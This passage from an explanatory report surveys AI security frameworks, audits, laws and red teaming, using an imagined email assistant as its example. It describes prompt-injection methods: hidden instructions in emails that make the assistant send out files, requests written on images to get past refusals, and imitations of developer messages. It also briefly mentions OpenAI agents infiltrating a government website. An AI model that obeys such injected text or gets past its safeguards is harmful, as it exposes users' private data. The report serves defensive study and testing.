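NIST is revising this framework after the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 instructed it to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. New attacks are not the main reason for the revision, and NIST has covered newer risks in companion documents instead. It published a profile for generative AI in July 2024 and, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework*, a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure in April 2026.

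A second NIST project applies its Cybersecurity Framework, a general guide to managing cyber risk, to AI. NIST published a preliminary draft, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (IR 8596; Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), on 16 December 2025, with comments due by 30 January 2026. The project covers the security of AI systems, attacks that use AI, and defences that use AI. Only the first concerns weaknesses like those in the email assistant. NIST held three online working sessions on the draft in April and May 2026, and its *Cyber AI Profile* page lists the project's status as "Reviewing Comments".

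The new name in that title comes from an executive order of 29 September 2026, which requires US government departments to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". NIST has not changed its older publications, so the same project can appear under two names.

The third NIST project, a set of control overlays, would be the most useful to the assistant's designers. SP 800-53 is NIST's catalogue of security controls for computer systems, and an overlay adapts those controls to one kind of system. NIST has proposed overlays for five cases: generative assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. The overlays are meant to protect confidentiality, integrity and availability, so they should be better suited to guarding against the theft of a user's files than against a jailbreak.

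NIST's overlays are late. In its January outline, *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026), NIST planned to release public drafts of the overview and the volume on predictive AI by the third quarter of fiscal year 2026, a quarter that ended in June. Yet NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, updated on 20 October 2026, lists only a concept paper and the January outline. NIST planned to finish the series in 2027 with the volume on agents last, so developers of agents will probably wait longest.

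In April 2025, the European standards organisation ETSI issued a technical specification (ETSI, 2025) with 13 principles, broken down into 72 smaller ones that an organisation can track individually. The specification covers the whole supply chain, from developers and vendors to the companies that integrate and operate AI systems. In December, ETSI published a full European Standard, EN 304 223, titled *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025).

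The European Standard keeps the 13 principles and divides them among five phases of a system's life, beginning with secure design and secure development. Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI* names indirect prompt injection and data poisoning among the risks the standard addresses. The standard has limited legal weight. Its entry in the Estonian standards catalogue, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists it as valid from 31 December 2025 but links it to no directive or regulation. A company may find it useful to comply, but compliance does not necessarily satisfy any European law.

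The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, publishes the most detailed of these frameworks, the AI Controls Matrix. Version 1.1 has 247 control objectives in 18 domains, according to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026). THE Journal's *Cloud Security Alliance Expands Agentic AI Governance Work* (2026) gave the total as 243 in May 2026, shortly before version 1.1 was released. One of the domains covers model security (Bregkou, *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*, 2026).

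Virtualization Review considers the accompanying material more important than the four added objectives, and this seems right. The new objectives change little, but a company can use the questionnaire, auditing guidelines and comparisons with other frameworks to avoid answering the same question several times. THE Journal mentions comparisons with ISO/IEC 42001, NIST's generative AI profile and the EU AI Act.

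The Alliance also runs an assurance programme called STAR for AI. Its first level is self-assessment, while Level 2 requires third-party certification to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage their AI systems. Such management standards cover policies, responsibilities and regular reviews.

| Framework | Audience | Unit of advice | Certification | Status in late 2026 |
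|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Any organisation that develops or uses AI | Activities under four functions | No, voluntary guidance | Version 1.0 in use, revision under way |
| NIST Cyber AI Profile (IR 8596) | Organisations that use AI or face attacks involving it | Cybersecurity Framework applied to AI | No, voluntary guidance | Preliminary draft, comments under review |
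| NIST control overlays | Developers and users of AI, divided by use case | SP 800-53 controls adapted to AI | No, implementation guidance | Concept paper and one outline |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Organisations that develop, provide or use AI | Requirements for a management system | Yes, by third parties | In use |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Developers, vendors, integrators and operators | 13 principles with detailed requirements | Sets requirements, but is not itself a certification scheme | Published December 2025 |
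| AI Controls Matrix | Cloud providers, their customers and others in the supply chain | 247 control objectives | Through STAR for AI | Version 1.1, released in mid-2026 |

A customer of the email assistant would want both a certificate and a specific rule. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate indicates that the company has a process for identifying risks and assigning responsibility for them, but not whether the assistant can send files to strangers. NIST's overlay for agents may eventually contain a control that specific. Until then, designers can get more direct help from SAIF's entry on agent permissions.

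### Protecting model weights

The theft of model weights calls for a different sort of framework, although Google includes it in its risk map as "model exfiltration". An outsider might copy the model by breaking into a cloud environment or taking over the account of an employee with privileged access, or such an employee might steal it. Google adds that the file is fairly small, so its size is not a major obstacle. When a company puts a model on a phone or another device, the attacker may also have physical access to the hardware.

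The map lists three controls for this risk: an inventory of models and data, restrictions on internal access, and secure development tools. Google's real example is Meta's Llama model, which leaked online, so people could use it without going through Meta's review of licence applicants. A model leak differs from most other security failures, such as a stolen password, mainly because the company cannot fix it by issuing a replacement.

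Google treats model extraction, the copying of a model through its answers, as a separate risk because securing the weights does not prevent it. Its example is Alpaca 7B, which Stanford researchers made by fine-tuning a small Llama model on 52,000 examples of instructions and responses. The control is to manage access to the application, for instance by limiting how many requests each customer can make. Such a limit slows copying, but an attacker with many accounts may get around it.

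A list of controls does not specify how strong each one must be. Google tells developers to "minimize" internal access to weights, and a company could claim to have done so with fifty authorised employees or with five. Either number might be low enough to stop a careless amateur but far too high to stop an intelligence service that can bribe or threaten staff. Nevo and colleagues (2024), at the US research organisation RAND, address this by defining five security levels by the attacker each should withstand. A developer that commits to one of these levels also reveals which attackers it does not expect to stop.

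Levels of this kind let developers match protection to a model's value. An old model with few dangerous abilities may need protection only from ordinary criminals, while a state might make a serious effort to steal the most capable one. But a claimed level is harder to verify than the safety of an email assistant. Testers can send an assistant a thousand malicious messages and count how many lead to a theft, but they cannot arrange a thousand attempts by a foreign intelligence service. The absence of a known theft also proves little, because a skilled thief may leave no trace. Assessors have to judge from the defences and what they know of such attackers, and careful assessors could reach different conclusions.

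Developers also need detailed measures to reach the level they choose. NIST's overlays will cover model weights, among other components. NIST also plans a volume of controls for AI developers, the fourth of five in its planned release order.

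## How compliance with a framework is checked

A company that adopts a security framework may still be easy to attack. The framework may omit the attack, the company may not do what the framework asks, or doing what it asks may not make the attack less likely to succeed. Researchers have studied what frameworks omit and auditors check whether companies comply, but hardly anyone has measured whether compliance reduces successful attacks.

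### Gaps in the frameworks

Madhavan, Yazdinejad and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities*, examined three documents that organisations sometimes treat as security guidance: NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a risk toolkit from the UK's data protection regulator, and ALTAI, the EU's self-assessment list for trustworthy AI. Five researchers read each document line by line and recorded every recommendation that could weaken security if a company followed it as written. They found 136 such concerns, with 78 in the NIST framework, 30 in the UK toolkit and 28 in ALTAI. For example, the UK toolkit suggests, but does not require, that companies map how data move through a system, and the NIST framework refers to "acceptable limits" without defining them.

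The researchers rated each concern for likelihood and severity and combined the two ratings into a risk level. They agreed closely on which passages were a problem. Four industry experts then reviewed a selection that favoured the most serious concerns. Of the concerns reviewed, the team kept only those that at least three of the experts accepted.

The study's best-known result is that the NIST framework leaves 69.23% of identified risks unaddressed, compared with 75% for ALTAI and 80% for the UK toolkit. Each figure is the number of concerns rated high or extremely high divided by the total number of concerns, so it does not measure the share of known attacks that a framework fails to cover. A framework with a single flaw, rated high, would score 100%, and one with fifty trivial flaws would score zero, however many attacks either covered.

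The percentages also do not match the study's own counts. The researchers rated 49 of the 78 NIST concerns high or extremely high, which is 63%. The same calculation gives 63% for the UK toolkit and 61% for ALTAI, so the difference between the frameworks almost disappears. The discussion section gives 56.41% for NIST, but Madhavan and colleagues still report 69.23% in the abstract of their July 2025 revision.

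The result therefore depends almost entirely on which concerns the researchers listed and how they rated them. They acknowledge that the ratings are subjective and that they judged each document in isolation, although companies combine several sets of controls. They also note that the UK toolkit and ALTAI were never meant as security standards. Their more reliable finding is that the documents are vague. Missing instructions were the most common problem in both the NIST framework (32 of 78 concerns) and ALTAI (19 of 28).

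*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) scored 16 frameworks against 193 threats to systems in which several agents work together. OWASP's work on agents scored highest, with 65.3% coverage. The frameworks did worst on unpredictable behaviour and data leakage, and five threats had no coverage in any framework.

The threats on this list come from about 1,700 candidates that a generative model produced from a long technical description of agent systems. A certified practitioner reviewed the candidates. The researchers instructed the model to explain how each threat differed from those that NIST and others had already documented for single AI systems. This kept the list focused on new problems but removed much of what the older frameworks cover, so a low score for one of those frameworks means little. The threats range from stolen data to inflated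 storage bills, and an overall percentage does not show which of them a framework misses.

Individual entries may be more useful than the totals. One entry describes an approval screen for scheduling follow-up emails that hides the five separate tools the agent will use. The email assistant's designers could add an approval step, as Google's framework recommends, and still leave users unable to tell what they are approving.

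Some gaps are organisational rather than technical. *AI Deployment and Cyber Governance Failures in Public-Sector Organizations* (2026) rates five general frameworks, including NIST's and ISO/IEC 42001, against common causes of failure in public bodies. None of the five deals with employees who use AI tools without permission. If a civil servant connects an email assistant to a work mailbox and tells nobody, the employer cannot apply any control to it.

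Coverage scores will remain hard to compare as long as every team writes its own list. *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities* (Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues, 2026) argues that the field still needs clear standards for classifying weaknesses specific to AI.

### What an assessor sees

In a self-assessment, such as the first level of STAR for AI, a company answers questions about its own practices. This costs little and can help a careful company find gaps, but no outsider checks the answers. The makers of the email assistant might honestly report that they restrict its permissions, without having noticed that it can open every file its user can.

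To certify a company to ISO/IEC 42001, an outside auditor examines its management system. The auditor usually reads policies and risk assessments, then interviews staff and samples records to see whether people follow them. For the email assistant, the auditor might see a register that lists prompt injection as a risk, the name of the person responsible for it and the minutes of the last review, but does not have to test the assistant by sending it a malicious email.

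ISO/IEC 42001 gives an auditor little basis for demanding stronger tests. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes that the standard's control on verification and validation requires organisations to define and document their measures but does not prescribe any. A company could therefore choose a weak test, run it on schedule and keep its certificate. The same paper describes STAR for AI and AIUC-1, a standard from the private Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, as ways of putting ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's framework into practice.

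Older certificates have the same limitation. SolarWinds makes network management software, and attackers sabotaged its build pipeline, the system that turns its code into finished products. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the company held two well-known security attestations, ISO 27001 and SOC 2, throughout the compromise. The breach shows that a company's management system can pass an audit while attackers are inside its product. It does not make certification worthless, since a certificate does not guarantee that attacks will fail.

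An audit can go deeper if the auditor has more access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside assessments of leading AI developers rely on public information and publicly available products. When developers share more, they can strongly influence the assessment's timing, scope and publication. The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves.

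| Level | What the auditor relies on | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mostly information from the company, about a particular system | Yes, the peak of current practice |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and fewer of the company's own statements, with a view of risks across the company | Recommended as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions still, across all relevant systems and processes | Not yet |
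| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet |

Depending on the level of the audit, the evidence could include a model's internals, records of training and computing use, governance records and interviews with staff. Such access would be especially valuable for checking the security of model weights, which is hard to test by attack. An auditor with access to the systems can at least count the employees who can copy the weights.

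Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions, even if correct, can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. They want each finding to come with the conditions under which it holds and to lapse when those conditions change. An ISO certificate, by contrast, normally lasts three years, with a check every year. If an email assistant gains a new tool the week after its audit, it may become much more dangerous but keep the same certificate.

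Some of the paper's co-authors would benefit from more auditing because they work for organisations, such as METR and Apollo Research, that assess AI companies. This is a reason for caution about how much auditing they recommend. Their point about access is still sound, because auditors who see only what a company chooses to show them can confirm little beyond the company's own account.

### Ratings by outsiders

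Outsiders can also rate a company without its consent. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, publishes an AI Safety Index. The institute gathers evidence about each developer on a set of indicators, and a panel of independent experts grades the developer on that evidence.

One indicator in a 2025 edition covers rewards for reporting flaws at seven developers. It records that Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for verified universal jailbreaks, that Google's programme excluded jailbreaks, and that DeepSeek, xAI and Zhipu AI had no programme. Panel members can see from this which companies invite outside scrutiny, but the entry doesn't give the number of flaws each programme found or how many of them the company fixed.

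Such entries also go out of date quickly. The same sheet lists only unpaid early access for OpenAI, which has since opened its safety reward programme. A larger problem for security is that the raters depend on what companies disclose. Developers have good reasons to keep some defences secret, so a company with strong but confidential protection for its weights could get a lower grade than one that describes mediocre protection at length. The index is best read as a measure of openness and stated policy.

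### Laws that turn frameworks into duties

Until recently, a company that ignored its own safety framework risked little more than embarrassment. Several laws now impose legal consequences for doing so, although most let the developer write the framework.

The EU's AI Act has placed duties on providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Providers of the most capable models must assess serious risks and secure those models. They can show that they comply by following the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice. Signing the code is voluntary, but a signatory commits to writing its own framework and stating which kinds of attacker its security should withstand. An auditor can then judge the defences against those attackers, as with RAND's security levels.

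California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish and follow a safety framework that covers how they secure unreleased model weights. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents. Laws of this kind make broken commitments punishable, but they also give cautious companies a reason to promise less, and in vaguer terms, because vague commitments are much harder to break than specific ones.

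On 10 November 2026 the Australian government announced that it would legislate six duties for frontier AI companies, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). Companies would have to maintain security controls throughout development and deployment, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation of their models, report incidents rapidly, publish safety and security frameworks, and respond to new standards as technology changes. A new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties".

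The Australian plan has no start date, and the government has not said which companies or models it will cover or what independent evaluation will involve. If evaluators are allowed to attack the models themselves, the law could produce evidence that ISO certification does not provide, but it will add little if they can only read documents. The plan appeared on the same day as the recommendations of a review into how OpenAI agents infiltrated an Australian government health website, which may explain its emphasis on reporting incidents.

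A law can also reward compliance instead of requiring it. Colorado's original AI Act recognised NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 as a basis for a legal defence, according to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026). The state repealed and replaced that law in 2026. Such a defence encourages adoption, but it is fair to the public only if following the framework reduces harm.

### Whether frameworks reduce successful attacks

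No published study appears to show that companies suffer fewer successful attacks after they adopt an AI security framework. Very little data exists for such a study, so the lack of one is not evidence that frameworks fail.

Public records of AI incidents are incomplete. *A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025) explains that the main databases depend on voluntary reports and use different definitions. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) narrowed 1,365 records from one of them, the AI Incident Database, to 480 relevant cases from 2020 to 2026. It describes these cases as a sample of publicly visible failures, not a census, and considers it unclear whether accountability mechanisms work once a deployed system causes harm.

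Better records alone would not show whether frameworks work. Companies that seek certification may already be more careful than others, which would make frameworks look effective even if they did nothing. Large companies may be both more likely to seek certification and more attractive to attackers, which would make frameworks look less effective than they are. And a company that follows the advice to log its agents' actions will notice thefts that a less careful competitor never discovers, so good security can increase the number of recorded incidents. A useful study would need to follow similar companies over time, count attacks the same way at each, and record when each company adopted which controls.

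Researchers have begun to examine what companies do in real incidents. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026) uses such cases to extend an MIT list of safeguards drawn entirely from published literature. This should make the list more realistic. But researchers cannot tell from failures alone which safeguards worked elsewhere, because prevented failures rarely leave a public record.

Without direct evidence, the case for frameworks rests on more modest benefits. They provide a common vocabulary, so a customer can ask a supplier about indirect prompt injection and get an answer to the same question. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) argues that standards also define minimum expectations and give companies a defensible way to demonstrate due diligence. The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, which studies the security of such systems, argues that no benchmark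 can measure whether an AI system is secure, which is a reason to take process seriously. It adds that conventional software security, after thirty years, also came to rely on standards for how organisations work.

One objection to these checks is that companies will improve whatever the assessor counts. *The security metrics that lie*, from the professional association ISACA, warns that organisations can meet their compliance milestones while their exposure to attack grows. Typical measures, such as the number of policies implemented or controls deployed, record activity rather than exposure. They also rely on the set of systems staying stable, but employees keep adding AI tools that the security team may not know about.

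Each view is right about a different kind of weakness. The thieves who stole customer data through Drift used keys that never expired, a mistake that an assessor with a checklist could have found quickly. Where the remedy is known and only has to be applied, a minimum standard probably prevents real harm. Prompt injection, however, has no complete remedy to put on a checklist. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, says that standards still have to define what counts as adequate protection for each part of a system. Until they do, an assessor can confirm that the email assistant has a filter for malicious messages, but must attack the assistant to find out how many get through.

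## Red teaming by people

The term "red teaming" comes from military exercises in which one team imitated the enemy to test a plan (Ren, Cheon and Li, *Organization Matters*, 2025). Computer security specialists later adopted it for simulated attacks in which a "blue team" defends the network.

### One exercise from start to finish

Suppose the makers of the email assistant want to test it before release. They first choose the system to test and the harm to look for. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) describe the practice of Microsoft's red team. They recommend starting from the harm and working back to the ways an attacker could cause it, because the findings are then more likely to reflect real risks. If the harm is private files reaching a stranger, the test must cover the mailbox, the files and the sending tool, since a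 model on its own cannot send anything.

The team then defines the attacker. Microsoft describes each test under five headings. One of its examples involves a similar assistant, which shows the user a malicious link because of a scammer's email. For the theft of files, the description might read as follows.

| Heading | The email assistant |
|---|---|
| System | The assistant with its mailbox, files and sending tool |
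| Actor | A stranger who knows the user's address but has no account |
| Tactics, techniques and procedures | Indirect prompt injection by email, then misuse of the sending tool, with the steps needed to repeat the attack |
| Weakness | The model confuses data with instructions, and the assistant can open any file while it reads mail |
| Impact | Private files leave the company |

Microsoft's testers use the ATT&CK and ATLAS names for tactics and techniques where possible, so other teams can recognise them. The actor can also be an ordinary user who runs into a failure by accident.

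Companies recruit red teamers according to the harms they want to test for. In *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) explain that OpenAI's staff usually choose the first areas to test, because they have seen the early results, and that outside experts then refine or widen the choice. OpenAI gave priority to the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's ability to act on its own when testing the language model GPT-4, but put more weight on misleading pictures and bias for the image generator DALL-E 3. Red teaming the email assistant requires people who have written prompt injections before, and some who know how its customers use their email.

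The company must also decide what the testers can access. With an unreleased model that has no safeguards, they can learn what the model can do, but some of their findings will not apply to the finished product. With an unreleased version that has safeguards, they can look for gaps that the company can close before release. Only the public product includes everything a real attacker would face, such as monitoring and account suspensions, but by then customers are exposed to the same flaws. For the email assistant, a nearly finished version connected to a trial mailbox of invented files would be a sensible choice.

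The testers might now send the assistant messages with hidden instructions, ask it for a summary and check whether any files leave the system. If an attempt fails, they reword the message or move the instruction to an attachment or a calendar invitation. They also try each message several times because the result can vary by chance.

OpenAI asks its testers to record the exact input and output, the type of problem, a risk rating and often the reasons for the rating. For an agent, the record also has to include which tools the agent used and in what order. Without these details, engineers may be unable to reproduce the attack.

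A red-team finding is easy to grade when the attack has clearly succeeded, for example by getting files out of a mailbox. Other findings fit no existing rule, so the company has to decide what behaviour it wants. When outsiders tested the speech feature of OpenAI's GPT-4o, the model sometimes answered in an imitation of the user's own voice. This happened without an attack, but people could use a model that copies voices for fraud. OpenAI used the testers' recordings to build safeguards and a test that detects departures from the approved voice.

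The last steps are to fix the problem and test again. At Microsoft, the red team only identifies risks, and the product teams develop the fixes. The makers of the email assistant might stop it from opening files while it summarises mail, and then resend the attack messages that worked before. OpenAI automates much of this retesting. For DALL-E 3, it took prompts from human testers, had GPT-4 write many more like them, and used a classifier to check that the system refused or safely rewrote each one. But a defence that stops all the old messages may still fail against a new one, so people also need to try new attacks on the repaired system. Microsoft did this with its Phi-3 models, alternating rounds of attack and repair.

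### Simple attacks on whole systems

Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018. By October 2024 the team had completed more than 80 operations on more than 100 products. The team learned that simple attacks often work as well as sophisticated ones, and sometimes better. Much academic research studies attacks that use a model's internal numbers to calculate an input that will produce a chosen output. These attacks take a lot of computing power and usually require full access to the model, which most commercial systems do not give.

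The successful attacks in Bullwinkel and colleagues' case studies are much cruder. One model that accepted both text and pictures usually refused to help with illegal activities when testers typed the request, but often complied when they wrote the same request on an image. In another case, the flaw was in an outdated component of a video application, not in the model. A specially made file could exploit the component to reach the company's internal systems. The developers updated the component and isolated it from the network.

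Other attacks combined several weaknesses. In one operation, testers used prompts in a less common language to discover an application's internal functions. They then planted instructions that made the application write a script to run those functions, and used the script to extract users' private data. Testing only the model would have missed this route, because it depended on what the surrounding software allowed.

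Bullwinkel and colleagues do not report how often simple and sophisticated attacks succeeded on the same products, so the lesson rests on experience rather than a controlled comparison. If a team mostly tries simple attacks, most of its successes will also come from simple attacks. But they cite an independent study of 100 web pages that had apparently evaded a phishing detector, which found that criminals had also relied on simple tricks, such as cropping or stretching a logo. ShadowLeak also needed only a carefully written email. A company with a small budget should therefore try simple attacks first.

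Microsoft's testers also conclude that developers must assume a model given untrusted text can produce any output, including whatever private information it can see. They do not expect to eliminate such attacks, but aim to make them cost more than they are worth to the attacker. They hope engineers will largely contain prompt injection, as they have buffer overflows, an old class of memory error. Like the comparison with SQL injection, this one may be too hopeful, because programmers know how to prevent a buffer overflow and have no comparable fix for prompt injection.

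Microsoft uses software to generate and score many of its attacks, but still relies on people where a test requires judgement. Models could recognise hate speech in another model's output fairly well, but were less reliable on medicine, cybersecurity and weapons, where Microsoft brought in specialists. People also have to judge how a reply might affect a user in distress, or what counts as harmful in another culture. Human judgement matters most in tests for harmful content. In a test of the email assistant, software can easily check whether the assistant has leaked a file, and people contribute more by noticing unexpected combinations of features. Microsoft's account dates from January 2025, and newer models may have narrowed the gap.

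### Testers from outside the company

OpenAI has used outside testers for its major releases since the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. Ahmad and colleagues say this is mainly because outsiders have knowledge that staff lack, and because they have less of a conflict of interest, which makes their findings more credible. The DALL-E testers found that they could get around the ban on sexual images by asking for things that merely looked similar, and OpenAI strengthened the safeguards before release.

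This independence is limited because OpenAI chooses the testers, decides what they can access and selects which findings to publish. Outside testers may also have their own research or business interests, and early access gives them an advantage over competitors. They may learn of attacks that would be dangerous if leaked, so OpenAI has to control who sees the results.

Microsoft announced a broader arrangement, the External Red Team Alliance, on 27 July 2026. Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* describes its two parts. Microsoft has given unrestricted funding to 18 university laboratories on six continents, and a network of specialists will test systems directly where Microsoft's own staff lack the language, regional knowledge or technical background.

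The known gifts are small. *Professor Emily Tseng's lab receives support through Microsoft's new AI safety initiative* (Pistorius, 2026) reports that the University of Washington received $25,000, and NYU (2026) reports the same amount for its Alignment Research Group. If all 18 laboratories received that much, the total would be $450,000. The gifts are unrestricted, so the researchers can study problems that Microsoft would not have chosen and have no obligation to test its products. Any direct improvement in those products will have to come from the network of specialists, and Microsoft has not announced how many people it will include or what they have found.

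Governments also take part. Microsoft announced in a May post, *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* (2026), that it would work with the centre and NIST on more systematic and repeatable ways of testing systems by attacking them. It also has an agreement with the UK's AI Security Institute.

### Public contests

A company can also invite the public to attack its AI systems. In August 2023, visitors to DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas, tried to make chatbots from several companies misbehave. Later contests have tested AI agents.

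The security company Gray Swan ran a much larger competition with the UK AI Security Institute from 8 March to 6 April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts against agents built on 22 models. They could choose from 44 scenarios, each with a stated rule that they tried to make an agent break. In one, an agent assisting a medical clerk had to keep other patients' records private. Participants competed for $171,800 in prizes without knowing which model they were attacking. Automated judges assessed each submission first, and participants could appeal to human experts.

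The participants succeeded more than 62,000 times, and every model broke its rules repeatedly. Indirect attacks, like the stranger's email, succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly to the agent. Some of the most common methods imitated a trusted part of the conversation, such as the developer's instructions or the model's own reasoning. These methods exploit the model's inability to separate instructions from data.

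Many attacks also worked on more than one model. Those that beat the more resistant models tended to beat the weaker ones too, and models from the same developer often shared weaknesses. Participants could reuse some attacks for different tasks with very few changes. One short template worked in 58% of the scenarios tested on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and in 33% on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. This is a risk for a company that relies on a competitor's model as a backup, since the same email might work against both models. But a developer can also learn about its own model from attacks on someone else's.

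The organisers kept 4,700 of the best attacks as a private test and tried them on 19 models. Most models, including two that had not been in the contest, broke nearly all of the rules within 10 to 100 attempts per scenario. Larger and more capable models were not consistently safer. The organisers had selected these attacks because they worked, so the result shows what an attacker with a good collection of attacks can do rather than how an average attacker would fare. The tools in the contest were simulated, and the models date from the spring of 2025 or earlier.

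A follow-up contest tested only indirect prompt injection and showed that newer models were still vulnerable to it. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports that 464 participants made 271,588 attempts on 13 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 family and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 family, and that 8,648 of them succeeded.

Gray Swan has since repeated the contest several times, most recently in August 2026. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November by the developer Reflection, also describes a three-week contest to attack agents running with the software that surrounds them in real products. Using that software should avoid the main weakness of simulated tools. Reflection calls the contest the largest and most realistic of its kind, but the company is one of its sponsors.

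### How instructions shape what testers find

Companies can mean very different things when they say they have red teamed a product. Feffer and Sinha (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, found no agreement on what such a test should include, and warned that presenting it as a solution to every risk verges on "security theater". Each company has to decide for itself, for example, what to tell the testers.

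*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods, of which 38 used human testers and 190 were automated. The instructions ranged from a single line to more than five hundred words. Some simply asked testers to make the model behave badly, while others named one risk and listed exactly what counted as harm.

The researchers then used a simulation to measure the effect of such differences. They adapted each of five sets of instructions written for human testers to three kinds of harm (physical, psychological and loss of autonomy) at three levels of detail, which gave 45 versions. A language model followed each version and wrote 100 attacks against each of five targets, which were other models or copies of itself. This produced 22,500 attacks, of which 20,812 remained after technical failures. Another model judged whether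 each of these had succeeded.

| Feature of the instructions | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Detail about the risk | Low 18.3%, medium 16.1%, high 17.3% |
| Length | Short 18.0%, medium 14.9%, long 19.2% |
| Examples of harm | With 21.7%, without 14.4% |
| Definitions of harm | With 15.1%, without 18.7% |

The small recovery at the highest level of detail came entirely from psychological harm. For the other two kinds of harm, more detail meant fewer successes. The researchers suggest that explicitly asking for something very dangerous makes a well-guarded model more likely to refuse, and that a narrow target can leave the attacker with fewer ideas.

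The results for examples and definitions are less certain. Some of the five original texts included them and others did not, so other differences between the texts could explain the gap. The study also counts successful attacks without establishing how many different weaknesses they exposed. Examples might raise the success rate merely because attackers copy them, which would do little to help a company find unknown flaws.

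The simulation's largest limitation is that no people took part. Repeating the experiment with a more advanced model gave the same main patterns, but human testers can ask questions, get bored or ignore their instructions. Feffer and colleagues present the simulation as a reason to run similar studies with people, which seems the right use for it.

The most practical finding is that changing the kind of harm named in the testers' instructions shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, nearly as much as changing the model under attack (1.31). If the makers of the email assistant tell testers to look for offensive summaries, readers of a report with few findings learn very little about the risk of stolen files. Companies should therefore publish their instructions, or at least describe them, along with the results.

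### When the findings are unwelcome

Red teaming is useful only if someone acts on the results. Ren and colleagues interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or worked closely with it, including company testers, contractors and university researchers. Eleven said testing began only after the software was built, and four said it sometimes came just before release. By then, fixing a design fault can delay the launch and waste months of work.

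Several interviewees described pressure to find fewer problems. On the fifth day of one test, a contractor's manager hinted that the testers should let the defenders win to avoid trouble later. Another contractor's team got into the internal systems of a weather prediction service and found that it could switch off sensors. The defenders had no way to fix the fault, and angry managers ordered the attacks to stop. In one government project, six junior testers faced seventeen senior engineers, which must have made it hard to insist on a finding.

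In other cases the organisation narrowed the search. An expert who tested a government chatbot received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and tried to make the chatbot produce them. Such a test may satisfy a regulator, but it can't reveal harms missing from the list. The same expert recalled a manager telling testers to avoid any attack already described online, on the assumption that the engineers would have fixed it. That assumption is unsafe, because old attacks carried over well in the Gray Swan contest.

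The work can also harm testers. Those who look for violent or sexual output may see a great deal of it. The risk is much lower for people who test an email assistant for data theft. Most of the interviewees' employers offered no formal psychological support. One woman said managers gradually moved the testing of pornographic material from men to women, partly because they thought women were less likely to leave. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend letting testers step away when they need to and giving them mental health support. Ahmad and colleagues also recommend fair pay and informed consent.

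The interviews cannot show how common these problems are, because the sample is small, comes from one country and was recruited partly through the participants' own contacts. More than half of the participants also had under a year's experience. The accounts from Microsoft and OpenAI have the opposite bias, since employees wrote them about their own companies. Neither company reports what share of its testers' findings led to a fix, which is the figure an outsider would most need to judge the programmes.

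Cost makes it harder to test early and often. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that exercises with outside experts take so much time and money that smaller organisations may not be able to run them at scale, and that results go out of date as the product changes. Ren and colleagues recommend testing throughout development instead of once at the end. If a short test found a problem with the email assistant while its designers were still deciding which files it can open, they might only need to change a setting. After release, fixing the same problem could mean removing a feature that customers already use.

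## Red teaming by machine

With automated red teaming, a company can try thousands of messages and repeat the test whenever its model changes. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, found its first successful prompt injections against Gemini models by hand. But human testers could not keep up with the pace of development, according to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025).

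### The attack loop

Most automated attacks repeat the same four steps. Against the email assistant, they would work as follows.

1. An attacker model proposes a message that contains a hidden instruction to send out private files.
2. The assistant under test, called the target, reads the message in a trial mailbox and responds.
3. A judge scores the response. The judge can be a simple program that checks whether a file has left the mailbox, or it can be another model.
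4. The attacker model receives the score, and often the response too, and uses them to write the next message.

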